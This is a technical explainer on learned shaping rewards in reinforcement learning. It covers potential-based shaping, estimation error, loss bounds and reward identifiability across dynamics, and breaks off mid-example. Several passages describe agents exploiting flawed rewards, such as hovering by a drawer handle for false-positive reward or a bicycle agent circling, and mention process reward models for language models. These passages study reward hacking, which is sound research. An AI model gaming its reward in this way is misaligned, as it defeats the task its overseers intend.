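# Learned Shaping Rewards: Estimation Error and Failure to Transfer Between Tasks

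## Reward shaping and how a shaping reward is learned

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. When the reward for reaching a goal is rare, reward shaping gives the agent extra rewards along the way. For example, a robot arm learning to pull open a drawer receives a reward of 1 when the drawer is open and 0 otherwise. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, train simulated arms on this task and several like it, with 500 time steps per attempt. An untrained arm moves mostly at random and rarely opens the drawer. Until it does so by luck, every attempt scores zero, so grasping the handle and slipping off scores no better than waving in the air.

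The *state* s is the situation the agent is in, here the positions of the arm and the drawer (18 numbers in the simulated version). An *action* a is what the agent does next, described by three numbers for the hand's movement and a fourth for the gripper. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of reaching each possible next state s′ after taking action a in state s. They depend on friction, weight and anything else that affects whether a pull moves the drawer. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

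A *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each reward is multiplied by γ once for every step of delay, and the *return* of an attempt is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … . With γ = 0.99 and an attempt that ends as soon as the drawer opens, opening it at step 50 gives a return of about 0.61, and at step 100 about 0.37. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) defines the *value* of a state as the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows a given policy. Under an optimal policy, the value of every state is at least as high as under any other policy. The agent earns a reward of 0 whether its hand is on the handle or half a metre away, but under a competent policy the state with the hand on the handle has the higher value. A good shaping reward gives the agent a signal of that difference early in training.

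### Direct addition and the potential form

The simplest shaping method adds a bonus r̂ to the task reward R, so that the agent trains on R + r̂. This is *additive shaping*, and it can change which behaviour is best. Suppose the arm gets 0.1 for every step on which it touches the handle. Holding on forever then gives a discounted return of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. Opening the drawer ends the attempt and adds at most 1 to whatever the arm has already collected, so the best policy is to grip the handle and never pull. Murphy gives a football example in which an agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

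Potential-based shaping pays for changes of state. A *potential* Φ(s) gives each state a score, and a move from s to s′ earns

F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task reward. Let Φ be 0.5 when the arm touches the handle and 0 when it does not. Reaching the handle now pays 0.495. Letting go on the next step costs 0.5, which discounting reduces to 0.495, so touching and releasing over and over earns nothing. Holding on without pulling costs 0.005 a step.

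Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding F to the task reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any function Φ. In tasks whose episodes end, the guarantee also requires the potential to be zero in every terminal state. They also proved a converse, that any other added reward may make a suboptimal policy optimal unless one assumes more about the task. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) states the converse more exactly, describing the potential form as the only reward one can add without changing the optimal policy under arbitrary dynamics. The theorem does not guarantee that an agent will find an optimal policy quickly, and a potential that scores closed drawers above open ones can send the arm the wrong way for a long time.

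Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) show in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* that the ideal potential Φ is V*, the value of each state under an optimal policy. With Φ = V*, the expected shaped reward is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. The agent can then recognise a mistake from the next reward, without waiting to see how the attempt turns out. Nobody has V* before solving the task, so a model fitted to data is used instead. The *estimation error* is the difference between the model's output and the shaping reward it should approximate.

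### Five ways to learn the reward

Regression on reward labels is the most direct method. People watch recorded attempts and assign a number y to each moment, and a network learns to reproduce the numbers, typically by minimising the squared error (r̂(s) − y)² summed over the data. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a variant called reward sketching, which saves labour by having a user draw a rough curve of reward over a whole recording instead of scoring every time step. Human labellers notice things that a clock or a position sensor misses, such as an unstable grasp, but their labels are expensive and partly subjective. The label can also be a yes or no. For a drawer-opening task, Liu's course notes, *Reward Learning*, describe training a classifier on states in which the drawer is open and states in which it is not. The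 classifier estimates the probability of success c(s), and the agent receives c(s) or its logarithm as its reward. Liu recommends including states that the current policy visits among the negative examples, because the agent's reward in those states will depend on the classifier.

People often find it easier to compare two things than to score one, which is the reason for learning from pairwise preferences. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They fitted the reward with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. For clips σ¹ and σ², with the sums running over the steps of each clip,

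P(σ¹ preferred to σ²) = exp(Σ r̂(σ¹)) / [exp(Σ r̂(σ¹)) + exp(Σ r̂(σ²))].

When the two totals are equal, the formula predicts an even split, and when they differ by 1, it predicts that people choose the clip with the higher total 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts r̂ so that these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. Müller and Kudenko apply the same formula to pairs of single images, and a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, judges each pair using a short description of the goal.

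A third approach starts from demonstrations. An expert opens the drawer many times, and a discriminator learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's. The agent earns more reward the more its behaviour resembles the expert's, the discriminator trains again on the improved agent, and the two alternate. In the version that Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed, the discriminator's estimate that a step came from the expert is

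D(s,a,s′) = exp f(s,a,s′) / [exp f(s,a,s′) + π(a|s)],

where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent's own policy takes action a in state s. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which works out as f(s,a,s′) − log π(a|s). Their f has a potential built into it: f(s,a,s′) = g(s,a) + γh(s′) − h(s). The intention is for h to absorb whatever merely shapes the reward, so that g is left as the part worth carrying elsewhere. An ordinary discriminator, without this structure, is a poor thing to keep. Once the agent imitates the expert perfectly, Fu and colleagues point out, it outputs 0.5 everywhere and no longer distinguishes good states from bad.

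Videos can provide progress labels with almost no manual labeling. In a recording of a successful attempt, later frames are usually closer to the goal than earlier ones, so frame t of a video with T frames can be labeled t/T. Alternatively, the model can learn to put shuffled frames back in order. Zhang and colleagues list several outputs of such models, including an absolute progress score for a state and a signed change between a "before" and an "after" image. The weakness of this approach is that it assumes progress is steady over time. An arm that spends four seconds lining up its fingers and half a second pulling makes most of its visible progress at the end. Videos of only successful attempts also contain few examples of progress being lost.

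The same scheme applies to text. In Liu's account of a language model writing out a solution, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the reward often comes only when the answer is complete. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the common reward model for text, which applies the Bradley-Terry formula to pairs of whole completions and so gives one score at the end. With step labels, which are finer-grained, a person or another model marks each step of, say, a mathematical derivation as sound or faulty, and a *process reward model* learns to predict the mark for steps it has not seen.

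### How the model's output enters training

The output of any of these methods can be added directly to the reward or used as a potential. Müller and Kudenko compare the two uses with one preference model. In one arm, they add the model's score to the sparse task reward. In the other, they squash the score into the range from 0 to 0.9 and use it as the potential Φ, which is set to zero at terminal states. Because the goal reward is 1 and Φ is at most 0.9, the step into a terminal goal state still gives a reward of at least 0.1.

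Most methods that use a discriminator add its reward directly to the task reward. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Diverse Visuomotor Skills* (2018) trains robot policies on λ·r_gail + (1 − λ)·r_task, where r_gail is the discriminator's reward. *Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning* (2018) subtracts α log D from the task reward. Its D follows the opposite convention and is low for the good trajectories that the agent should imitate. *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models* (2020) instead derives a potential from imperfect demonstrations. Value estimates are natural potentials, and Zou and colleagues use a value function learned across many related tasks as one. *APF+* (2025) learns its potential from only the agent's own experience during training. A process reward model can serve either as a reward added after each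 step or as a potential that scores the text so far.

Progress models are easily confused with potential-based shaping because many of them use the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which only lacks the γ. The two differ by (1 − γ)Φ(s′). With γ = 0.99, the agent receives an extra 1 per cent of the score at every step just for being in a well-rated state, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the optimal policy is unchanged. Müller and Kudenko raise a similar objection to an earlier method that rewards differences between scores outside the potential framework.

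### What a test without the task reward can show

Many experiments on learned rewards involve no shaping in the strict sense, because the learned reward is the only one the agent gets. Christiano and colleagues work this way because they want to train agents where no task reward exists, and *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) follows the same framework. Some tests also use a *frozen reward*, which stays fixed while a new agent trains on it.

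Such a test gives direct information about the model but only indirect information about shaping. If an arm trained on r̂ alone learns to hover beside the handle, r̂ very probably gives too much reward for hovering. The effect of this fault on shaping depends on how r̂ is used. If r̂ is added to the task reward at a small weight, the fault may do little harm, because the reward for opening the drawer is larger than the reward for hovering. At a large weight, the arm hovers again. If r̂ is used as a potential, it cannot make hovering optimal, but it may still slow training considerably.

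Success with r̂ as the sole reward also carries over only partly to its use as a bonus. If an arm trained on r̂ alone opens the drawer, this shows that r̂ guides it in the right direction across the states it visited. Testing whether r̂ speeds up learning requires a comparison with an agent trained on the task reward alone. The scale of a bonus also matters, because multiplying it by 100 changes its weight relative to the task reward, whereas multiplying a sole reward by 100 leaves its optimal policies unchanged. Zhang and colleagues add that better policy performance does not by itself prove that a reward is faithful to progress, since exploration, reset design and the dynamics also affect performance.

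The test is the wrong one to use in one case, when F, in potential form, is the agent's only reward. The task reward is then zero everywhere, so all policies are equally good without shaping, and by the theorem they remain equally good with it. Even the ideal potential would not make one policy better than another.

### Inaccuracy, ambiguity and missing coverage

A learned shaping reward may be inaccurate even on its *source task*, the task whose data trained the model, because the labels are noisy or too few, or the network is too small to learn the pattern. On the drawer task, for instance, Müller and Kudenko's vision-language model judged 47.7 per cent of image pairs correctly, slightly below the 49.5 per cent that always picking the same side would achieve. Fresh data from the source task reveal this sort of error, provided that trustworthy labels are available.

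Even perfect and unlimited data can leave the reward undetermined, because different rewards may fit the data equally well. This is the problem of *identifiability*. Bradley-Terry comparisons of clips of equal length depend only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to the reward at every step changes no prediction. Christiano and colleagues normalise their rewards to a mean of zero for that reason. In shaping, the constant matters. An extra 0.1 a step, like the handle bonus, rewards the arm for delaying opening the drawer. Demonstrations leave the reward even less determined since, as Fu and colleagues explain, an expert's behaviour cannot in general distinguish a reward from the same reward plus any potential-based term. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues such ambiguities for different kinds of data and argues that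 whether one is a problem depends on what the reward is for. More data of the same kind will not remove an ambiguity, but data of another kind, or behaviour from several tasks, sometimes will.

The remaining problem is *coverage*. The *target task*, where the model is used, may contain states that the source data lack, such as a different drawer, a new camera angle or a stiffer runner. The problem can also arise in the original task, because a new agent has its own *state distribution* (how often it visits each state) and may reach states that no demonstrator visited. According to Liu's notes, training pushes an agent towards states where the learned reward may be least reliable, since errors in its favour raise its reward just as real progress does. The result is a *false positive reward*, a high reward for behaviour that does not advance the task. For example, if a progress model is trained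 only on successful videos, they may never show a hand tugging at the wrong cabinet, so nothing in training determines the score for that action.

Missing coverage also makes ambiguity worse. Two reward models can assign the same rewards to every state in the source data but different rewards to states with the stiff drawer. Which model training produces may depend on arbitrary factors such as the network's initial weights.

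## Theory: how an error in the shaping reward reaches the policy

A faulty reward model can change which policy is best if training adds its output to the task reward, but not if training uses the output as a potential. A few lines of algebra show how much an added error can lower the policy's return on the task, and why most of the error cancels in a potential.

### Errors in an added reward

Let r* be the shaping reward that the model should approximate and r̂ the model's output, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε at any step. The agent should train on R + r*, but it trains on R + r̂. At step t the difference counts for at most γᵗε, so the return of any policy changes by at most

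ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

Let π* be the best policy under R + r* and π̂ the best under R + r̂. The error can make π* look worse than it is by up to ε/(1 − γ), and it can make π̂ look better than it is by the same amount. The agent prefers π̂ as long as it looks at least as good as π*, so the true value of π̂ can be lower by up to

2ε/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2, twice the single reward of 1 in the drawer task from the previous section. A model that is accurate to within 0.01 at every step therefore does not guarantee that the arm will ever open the drawer. Suppose r* is zero, and the model overestimates the reward for hovering beside the handle by 0.01 a step and underestimates the reward for the final pull by 0.01. The arm then hovers, because hovering forever appears to be worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, while opening the drawer on the next step appears to be worth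 0.99.

A false positive of 0.02 per step, collected forever, is worth 2 after discounting, twice what the arm could get by opening the drawer at once. A time limit barely changes this, since 500 steps of hovering are worth 1.99. The arm loses at most 1 in task reward here, because that is the most it could get from the task. The loss can reach 2 only in a task that gives reward continuously. If one policy receives a true reward of 0.02 at every step and another receives none, errors of −0.01 per step on the first and +0.01 on the second make their estimated rewards equal, and an agent that chooses the second loses 2.

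The bound grows quickly with the discount factor. For the same ε, it is 0.2 at γ = 0.9 and 20 at γ = 0.999. The bound is also proportional to the weight on r̂ in the training reward.

Such loops also occur with hand-written rewards. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), quoted in University of Toronto lecture slides, trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

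The ε in the bound is the worst error anywhere, whereas a test on held-out data usually reports an average. A more precise version of the argument shows which averages matter. Write e = r̂ − r* for the error, positive where the model overrates. Then the loss is at most

[average of e under π̂ − average of e under π*] / (1 − γ),

where each average weights states and actions by how often the policy visits them, with discounting. Overrating does harm where the trained agent goes, and underrating does harm where the best policy would have gone. Suppose the model is exact on 99.9 per cent of the source data and overrates the remaining 0.1 per cent by 0.02. Its average error on the data is 0.00002. An agent that learns to stay in the overrated states has an average error of 0.02, a thousand times as large. Nobody can measure this average before training, because the state distribution of π̂ does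 not exist until the agent has learned.

An added reward can also do harm without changing the best policy. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, compare three grid worlds in which the agent has 13 steps, just enough to reach the goal without a detour. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. In the second grid, a trail of small rewards, each worth 1/26 on the first visit, leads towards the goal, and in the third a similar trail leads to the wrong corner. The best policy is the same in all three. The agent takes a random action with a small probability p and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. In the third grid it learns to follow the trail into the corner and keeps doing so, because it would need a long run of lucky random moves to reach the goal instead.

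Dann and colleagues bound the number of attempts needed for learning. The main factor in their bound is (A/p)ᴴ, where H is the number of steps in the route and A is the number of actions available. With four actions, p = 0.1 and a 13-step route, this is 40¹³, or about 7 × 10²⁰. In the second grid, the agent only has to find the next reward by chance, so the number of steps between rewards replaces H. If the rewards are three steps apart, the factor is 40³ = 64,000.

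### How optimisation selects overestimates

Even a model whose errors average zero will overrate the policy the agent chooses. Suppose the agent chooses among 100 equally good policies, and the model's error in the return of each one is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The agent takes the policy with the highest score, which is the one with the highest error. The highest of 100 such draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the model overrates the chosen policy by about 0.25. The average overestimate is 0.15 with 10 policies and 0.32 with 1,000.

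Selection does no harm in this example because all the policies are equally good. If we add one policy that is truly better than the rest by 0.1, it is selected only about 8 per cent of the time, because its advantage of one standard deviation plus its own error must exceed the largest of 100 other errors.

Real errors are neither independent nor normal. Policies that visit similar states share most of their errors, so a million policies may amount to far fewer independent draws. But a learned reward may also be accurate on most behaviour and badly wrong on a little of it, in which case the selected policy's error is much larger than a normal distribution would suggest. In both cases, a stronger search finds larger errors. Accuracy on source data does not reveal them because it is averaged over all the behaviour in the data, while the agent keeps only the behaviour that scores best.

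### Errors in a potential

If the model's output serves as a potential, most of its error cancels. Over an attempt of N steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})].

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and both times with the same discount. The sum therefore telescopes to

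γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the attempt never ends and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's return from a state s by the same amount, −Φ(s). If the model overrates s by 0.3, every policy's return from s drops by a further 0.3, and the ranking of the policies doesn't change.

Differences in return between policies also stay the same. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the best shaped return falls 0.05 short of the best task return, so the guarantee covers agents that never become optimal. But with an added reward, a policy could come within 0.05 of the best score on R + r̂ and never open the drawer.

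In the handle example from the previous section, if the arm holds on forever without pulling, the small penalties for doing so add up, after discounting, to exactly the 0.495 it received for reaching the handle. The arm would therefore gain nothing from an undeserved score for that position.

### Potential left over at the end of an episode

When an episode ends at step N, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains in the return. It depends on the final state and therefore on the agent's actions. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two terminal states. The first has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no task reward and a potential of 1,000. From a state with potential 0, the shaped return is 100 + 10γ for moving to the first and 1,000γ for moving to the second. The agent prefers the second whenever γ is greater than 10/99,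 or about 0.10.

Grześ solves the problem by setting the potential to zero at the state where an episode stops. The final shaping reward is then −Φ(s_{N−1}), which cancels whatever potential the agent has built up. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the last step's shaping reward to zero, but this does not solve the problem because the states just before the end may have unequal potentials too, and nothing then cancels them. The same rule of zero potential applies when a time limit ends an episode, so a state can have zero potential in an episode that stops there and its usual potential in an episode that passes through it.

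The leftover depends on the episode's length and the discount. If an arm stops in a state with a potential of 0.9 and the discount is 0.99, the leftover is 0.9 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.006, after 500 steps and about 0.54 after 50. Without discounting, it is 0.9 for any episode length. This mistake is easy to make with a learned potential because the network scores every state it receives, including the last one.

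### A wrong potential as a wrong starting guess

A potential with the correct ending can still slow the agent down. Many algorithms keep a *Q-value* Q(s,a), an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step, Q-learning moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards a new target:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)].

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners. The first starts with estimates Q₀(s,a) and receives the shaping reward, while the second starts with Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping reward. On the first update, shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the bracket for the first learner. The second learner's starting values add the same amount, γΦ(s′) through the maximum and −Φ(s) through the last term.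 By induction, the corrections remain equal as long as both learners have the same experience. Their estimates therefore differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in s, so any rule that depends only on differences between the actions' estimates makes the same choices for both.

A potential is therefore equivalent to a first guess about the value of each state. Experience eventually corrects errors in that guess, but the time this takes varies greatly. Suppose the arm gets its gripper stuck in the wrong cabinet, where no action earns any reward, and the potential rates this state at 0.5 instead of 0. With α = 0.1, if an action led to a correctly rated state, each update would remove a tenth of the error in its estimate, which would fall below 0.01 after 38 updates. But because the gripper is stuck, every action leads back to the same state. Each update then moves the estimate a tenth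 of the way toward 0.99 times itself, which removes only a thousandth of the error, so reaching 0.01 takes about 3,900 updates for each action. Errors also persist when several overrated states lead to one another, because each state's estimate keeps the others high.

Wiewiora notes that in tasks where the agent has to reach a goal, guesses that are too low, which start Q-values below their optimal level, can make the time to find the goal exponential in the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, high starting values keep it polynomial, because the agent tries each option, gets less than the estimated value and moves on to the next. Dann and colleagues likewise attribute the practical gains from potential-based shaping to optimistic or pessimistic starting values. A potential does not change the return of any policy, so in their analysis it does not change the efficiency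 of random exploration.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence between shaping and starting Q-values "unrealistically strict", since two learners would seldom see the same sequence of samples. Wiewiora proves the equivalence for tables of Q-values and leaves open whether shaping has an additional benefit in continuous state spaces. The equivalence also requires a fixed potential, so if the model keeps learning while the agent trains, no single set of starting values reproduces the effect of shaping.

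### Scale, offset and noise

The initial Q-values matter even if the potential is perfect. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent the ideal potential V* on a 25-by-25 grid. Q-learning soon found the way when its values started at 0, but it had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or 1. If every estimate starts at Q₀, the first update raises an action's value only when the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. That update can therefore lower the value of a good action if Q₀ is too high, or raise the value of a bad one if Q₀ is too low.

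Their remedy is to shift the potential of every non-terminal state by the constant b/(γ − 1). This adds b to the reward for each transition between non-terminal states without changing the preferences among those states. If an ordinary step gives reward r, setting b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r removes the mismatch.

Müller and Kudenko tested this on a grid with γ = 0.95, a potential that measured the distance to the goal exactly, and starting values of −1, 0 and 1. When only the goal gave a reward, the agent converged within 250,000 steps with the matching b but with no other value they tried. When every step gave a reward of −1, results with the matching shift were erratic, and the agent learned quickly in some runs but did not converge in others. With starting values of 0, the matching shift is b = 1, which lowers every non-terminal potential by 20. Terminal states must keep a potential of zero, so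 the shift alone adds 20 to the reward for entering any of them. These include states where the time limit ended an earlier episode, and some agents kept returning to such states instead of looking for the goal.

The same shift helped in two tests with neural networks. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill and receives a reward of −1 at each step. Of the shifts tested, only 0 and 1 let the agent solve the task reliably, and 1, which cancels the step penalty, gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole and receives a reward of 1 at each step, shifts of zero or below sped up learning, and positive shifts left performance close to zero. A constant error in a learned potential is such a shift. By the theorem, it doesn't change which policies are optimal, but in these experiments it determined whether the agent learned within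 its training budget.

The shaping reward can also penalize small improvements. A move that raises the potential by δ earns γ(Φ + δ) − Φ, which is negative whenever δ is smaller than Φ(1 − γ)/γ. At Φ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, this threshold is about 0.009. An arm that makes steady progress over 500 steps gains only 0.002 a step, so near the goal it receives a small penalty for moving in the right direction, even if the progress score is perfect.

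Noise in the model makes this worse, because shaping subtracts each state's score from the next state's score. If the errors at successive states are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05, the error in the shaping reward has a standard deviation of about 0.07, roughly 35 times the real progress. Errors that change slowly from state to state largely cancel in the subtraction. A large error in the potential that is the same across neighbouring states can therefore do less harm than a small one that jumps between them.

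### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of estimating Q-values, making an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. If the potential is zero at the end, shaping shifts the return that follows step t by −Φ(s_t). Gupta, Chandak and colleagues proved in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) that this leaves the expected update unchanged. The shift is the same for every action in s_t, and the action probabilities always add up to 1, so the shift's effects on those probabilities cancel on average.

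The average update stays the same, but individual updates can vary more. For example, a policy with one parameter might make a single choice between two actions with equal probability, where the first gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0. The update is then 0.5 times the shaped reward after the first action and −0.5 times the shaped reward after the second.

| Potential of the state | Update after first action | Update after second action | Mean | Variance |
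|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5625 |

A potential of 0.5, the average reward in this state, removes the variance completely. A potential of 3 makes the variance 25 times what it would be without shaping, so the agent needs about 25 times as many samples for an equally precise update. Gupta and colleagues show that in such one-step problems the variance rises whenever a positive potential is more than twice the reward of every action. Overrating a state therefore slows a policy-gradient agent's learning without changing the average direction of its updates.

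### Two agents with flawed potentials

Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2014), in *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a deliberately flawed potential in Mountain Car. It rewarded the car for moving right, towards the goal, although the car first has to back up to the left. All learners learned from the same kind of random driving, so the potential could not affect which states they saw. Every five episodes, the researchers tested each learner's current best policy, with a reward of −1 per step, and they averaged the results over 1,000 runs of 100 episodes. In the first fifth of a run, the policies took an average of 379 steps with the flawed potential, compared with 785 without shaping. In the last fifth, the flawed potential made them slower, at 290 steps compared with 185 without shaping. In theory both learners end up with the same policy, but 100 episodes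 were too few for the shaped learner to recover.

A flawed potential did little harm in a more complex task. In *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data*, Malysheva, Kudenko and Shpilman (2020) trained a simulated two-legged runner using a potential built from the body positions of a weak runner that had trained for 12 hours. After 12 hours, the new agent was about as good as one trained without shaping, and after 20 hours it performed more than twice as well as the weak runner. Copying the weak runner would have limited the agent to that runner's speed. The potential probably did less harm here than in Mountain Car because even a poor runner's poses have a lot in common with good ones, whereas the push to the right opposes a move the car has to make.

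### Trusting the guess to shorten the horizon

With V* as the potential, an agent could act perfectly by looking one step ahead. Standard algorithms do not use this shortcut, as Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, point out, because they go on maximising the full long-term return. Their method takes a guess h at V*, called a heuristic, and changes both the reward and the discount:

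r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1 − λ)γ E[h(s′)],  γ̃ = λγ.

The mixing coefficient λ lies between 0 and 1. The agent faces the original task at λ = 1 and considers only the next reward and the heuristic's score for the next state at λ = 0. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the new discount γ̃ is about 0.94, and the agent's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ̃), drops from 100 steps to about 17.

The method gives up the guarantee of potential-based shaping to speed up learning. Cheng and colleagues prove that the value a policy loses in the original task is the sum of two terms. The *regret* arises because the agent has not fully solved the modified task, and the *bias* arises because that task differs from the original. A smaller λ makes the modified task easier to solve, which tends to reduce the regret, but it also increases the bias caused by a bad heuristic h. Adding a constant to h changes neither term.

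If h is within ε of V* everywhere, apart from such a constant, the bias is at most

ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)².

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.35 at λ = 0.95. It is loose at both extremes, giving 0.01 at λ = 1, where the bias is zero, and 100 at λ = 0. A direct argument gives a much tighter bound for λ = 0. Choosing an action by h instead of V* loses at most 2γε per step, or 2γε/(1 − γ) = 1.98 in total, which is almost the same as the bound for an added reward.

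A second bound treats overestimates and underestimates separately. Let Ṽ* be the best achievable value in the modified task. The bias is at most (1 − λ)γ times the sum of two totals:

- the shortfall V* − h over the states that the best policy visits, discounted by λγ;
- the excess h − Ṽ* over the states that the agent's own policy visits, discounted by γ.

Because of the discounts, overestimates add more to the bound than underestimates of the same size. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, an underestimate of 0.1 at every state on the best path adds 0.08 to the bound, while an overestimate of 0.1 at every state on the agent's path adds 0.50. Overestimates also tend to build up where the agent spends its time, because high scores draw the agent to those states. Underestimates do no harm in states that the best policy never enters.

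The second total cannot add to the bias if the heuristic h is *improvable*, meaning that every state s has an action whose reward plus the next state's discounted heuristic score is at least h(s). The value function of any policy is improvable, and so is h = 0. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), which applies this analysis to false positives, notes that overrating a single state can remove this property. Learning methods that score unfamiliar states low can produce improvable heuristics from data that cover only part of the task, as long as the data include the states that the best policy visits.

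Underestimates can still mislead the agent. In a small example, Cheng and colleagues place an agent on a chain of ten states and try the values of two poor policies, one short-sighted and one random, as heuristics. The short-sighted policy's value leads the agent the wrong way at λ = 0.5. The random policy earns less from the starting state, but its value leads the agent the right way because it rises and falls along the chain in the same pattern as V*.

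Low scores are not preferable for every algorithm. R-max treats every unfamiliar state as excellent until it has tried that state often enough. According to Grześ, it keeps its efficiency guarantee when the potential is zero at goals, constant across familiar states and zero or higher in unfamiliar ones. Overestimating an unfamiliar state only leads the agent to visit it, and the visit corrects the error. In heuristic-guided learning with λ fixed below 1, however, the score remains part of the reward after the agent has visited the state, so experience never cancels it.

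For this reason Cheng and colleagues raise λ towards 1 during training, which gradually removes the heuristic from the objective. They tested the method with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control, on five simulated robots, using 30 random seeds per setting. For four of the robots, they learned the heuristic by regression on returns from a mix of policies. Their method learned faster than soft actor-critic alone on all five, although the gain was minor on one and the method may have settled on a worse solution on another. Using the same heuristics as potentials gave worse results than no shaping. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the change in the scale of the rewards, to which the algorithm is sensitive, and to the agent still having to plan over the full horizon. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best setting kept λ near 0.95 throughout training, and performance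 dropped when they raised it above 0.98.

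## Theory: why a reward learned under one set of dynamics can mislead under another

A learned reward can rank every policy correctly in its source task and still rank policies wrongly when the dynamics change. This can happen even with unlimited demonstrations, because the learned reward and the true one lead to the same expert behaviour in the source task.

### What an expert's behaviour reveals

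*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, which requires an assumption about how the expert acts. An *optimal* expert takes only the best actions. A *Boltzmann-rational* expert takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s,a)), where Q*(s,a) is the value of taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. Mistakes that lose more value are therefore rarer, and β sets how much rarer. A *maximum-causal-entropy* expert maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly.

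*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* works out which rewards remain possible after unlimited observation of each kind of expert, for tasks with finitely many states and actions. Both noisy kinds of expert leave the reward free to change in two ways:

- *Potential shaping* adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for any potential Φ, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.
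- *Successor-state redistribution* moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. If a pull opens the drawer half the time, a reward of 1 for every pull is equivalent to a reward of 2 when the drawer opens and 0 when it stays shut. Redistribution also permits any change to the reward for a transition that has probability zero.

An optimal expert's behaviour is consistent with more reward functions than a Boltzmann-rational expert's, because it shows which action is best but not by how much. If β is known, how often a Boltzmann-rational expert chooses right over left reveals the difference in value between them. If right is better, an optimal expert always goes right, whether the difference is 1 or 100.

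Demonstrations from noisy experts leave some ambiguity about the reward, but this ambiguity does no harm in the source task. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies in a task the same way if and only if they differ by potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. But redistribution depends on the task's dynamics and potential shaping depends on its discount factor, so a change to the reward that is harmless in one task may not be harmless in another.

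### An example with two swapped transitions

An example is an undiscounted task in which the action left leads from the start to state L and the action right leads to state R. Leaving R gives a reward of 1, leaving L gives a reward of 0, and leaving either state ends the episode. We shape this reward with a potential Φ that is 5 at R and 0 elsewhere, and store the result as a reward for each state-action pair.

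| Step | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right from the start | 0 | 0 + 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Left from the start | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving R | 1 | 1 + 0 − 5 = −4 |
| Leaving L | 0 | 0 |

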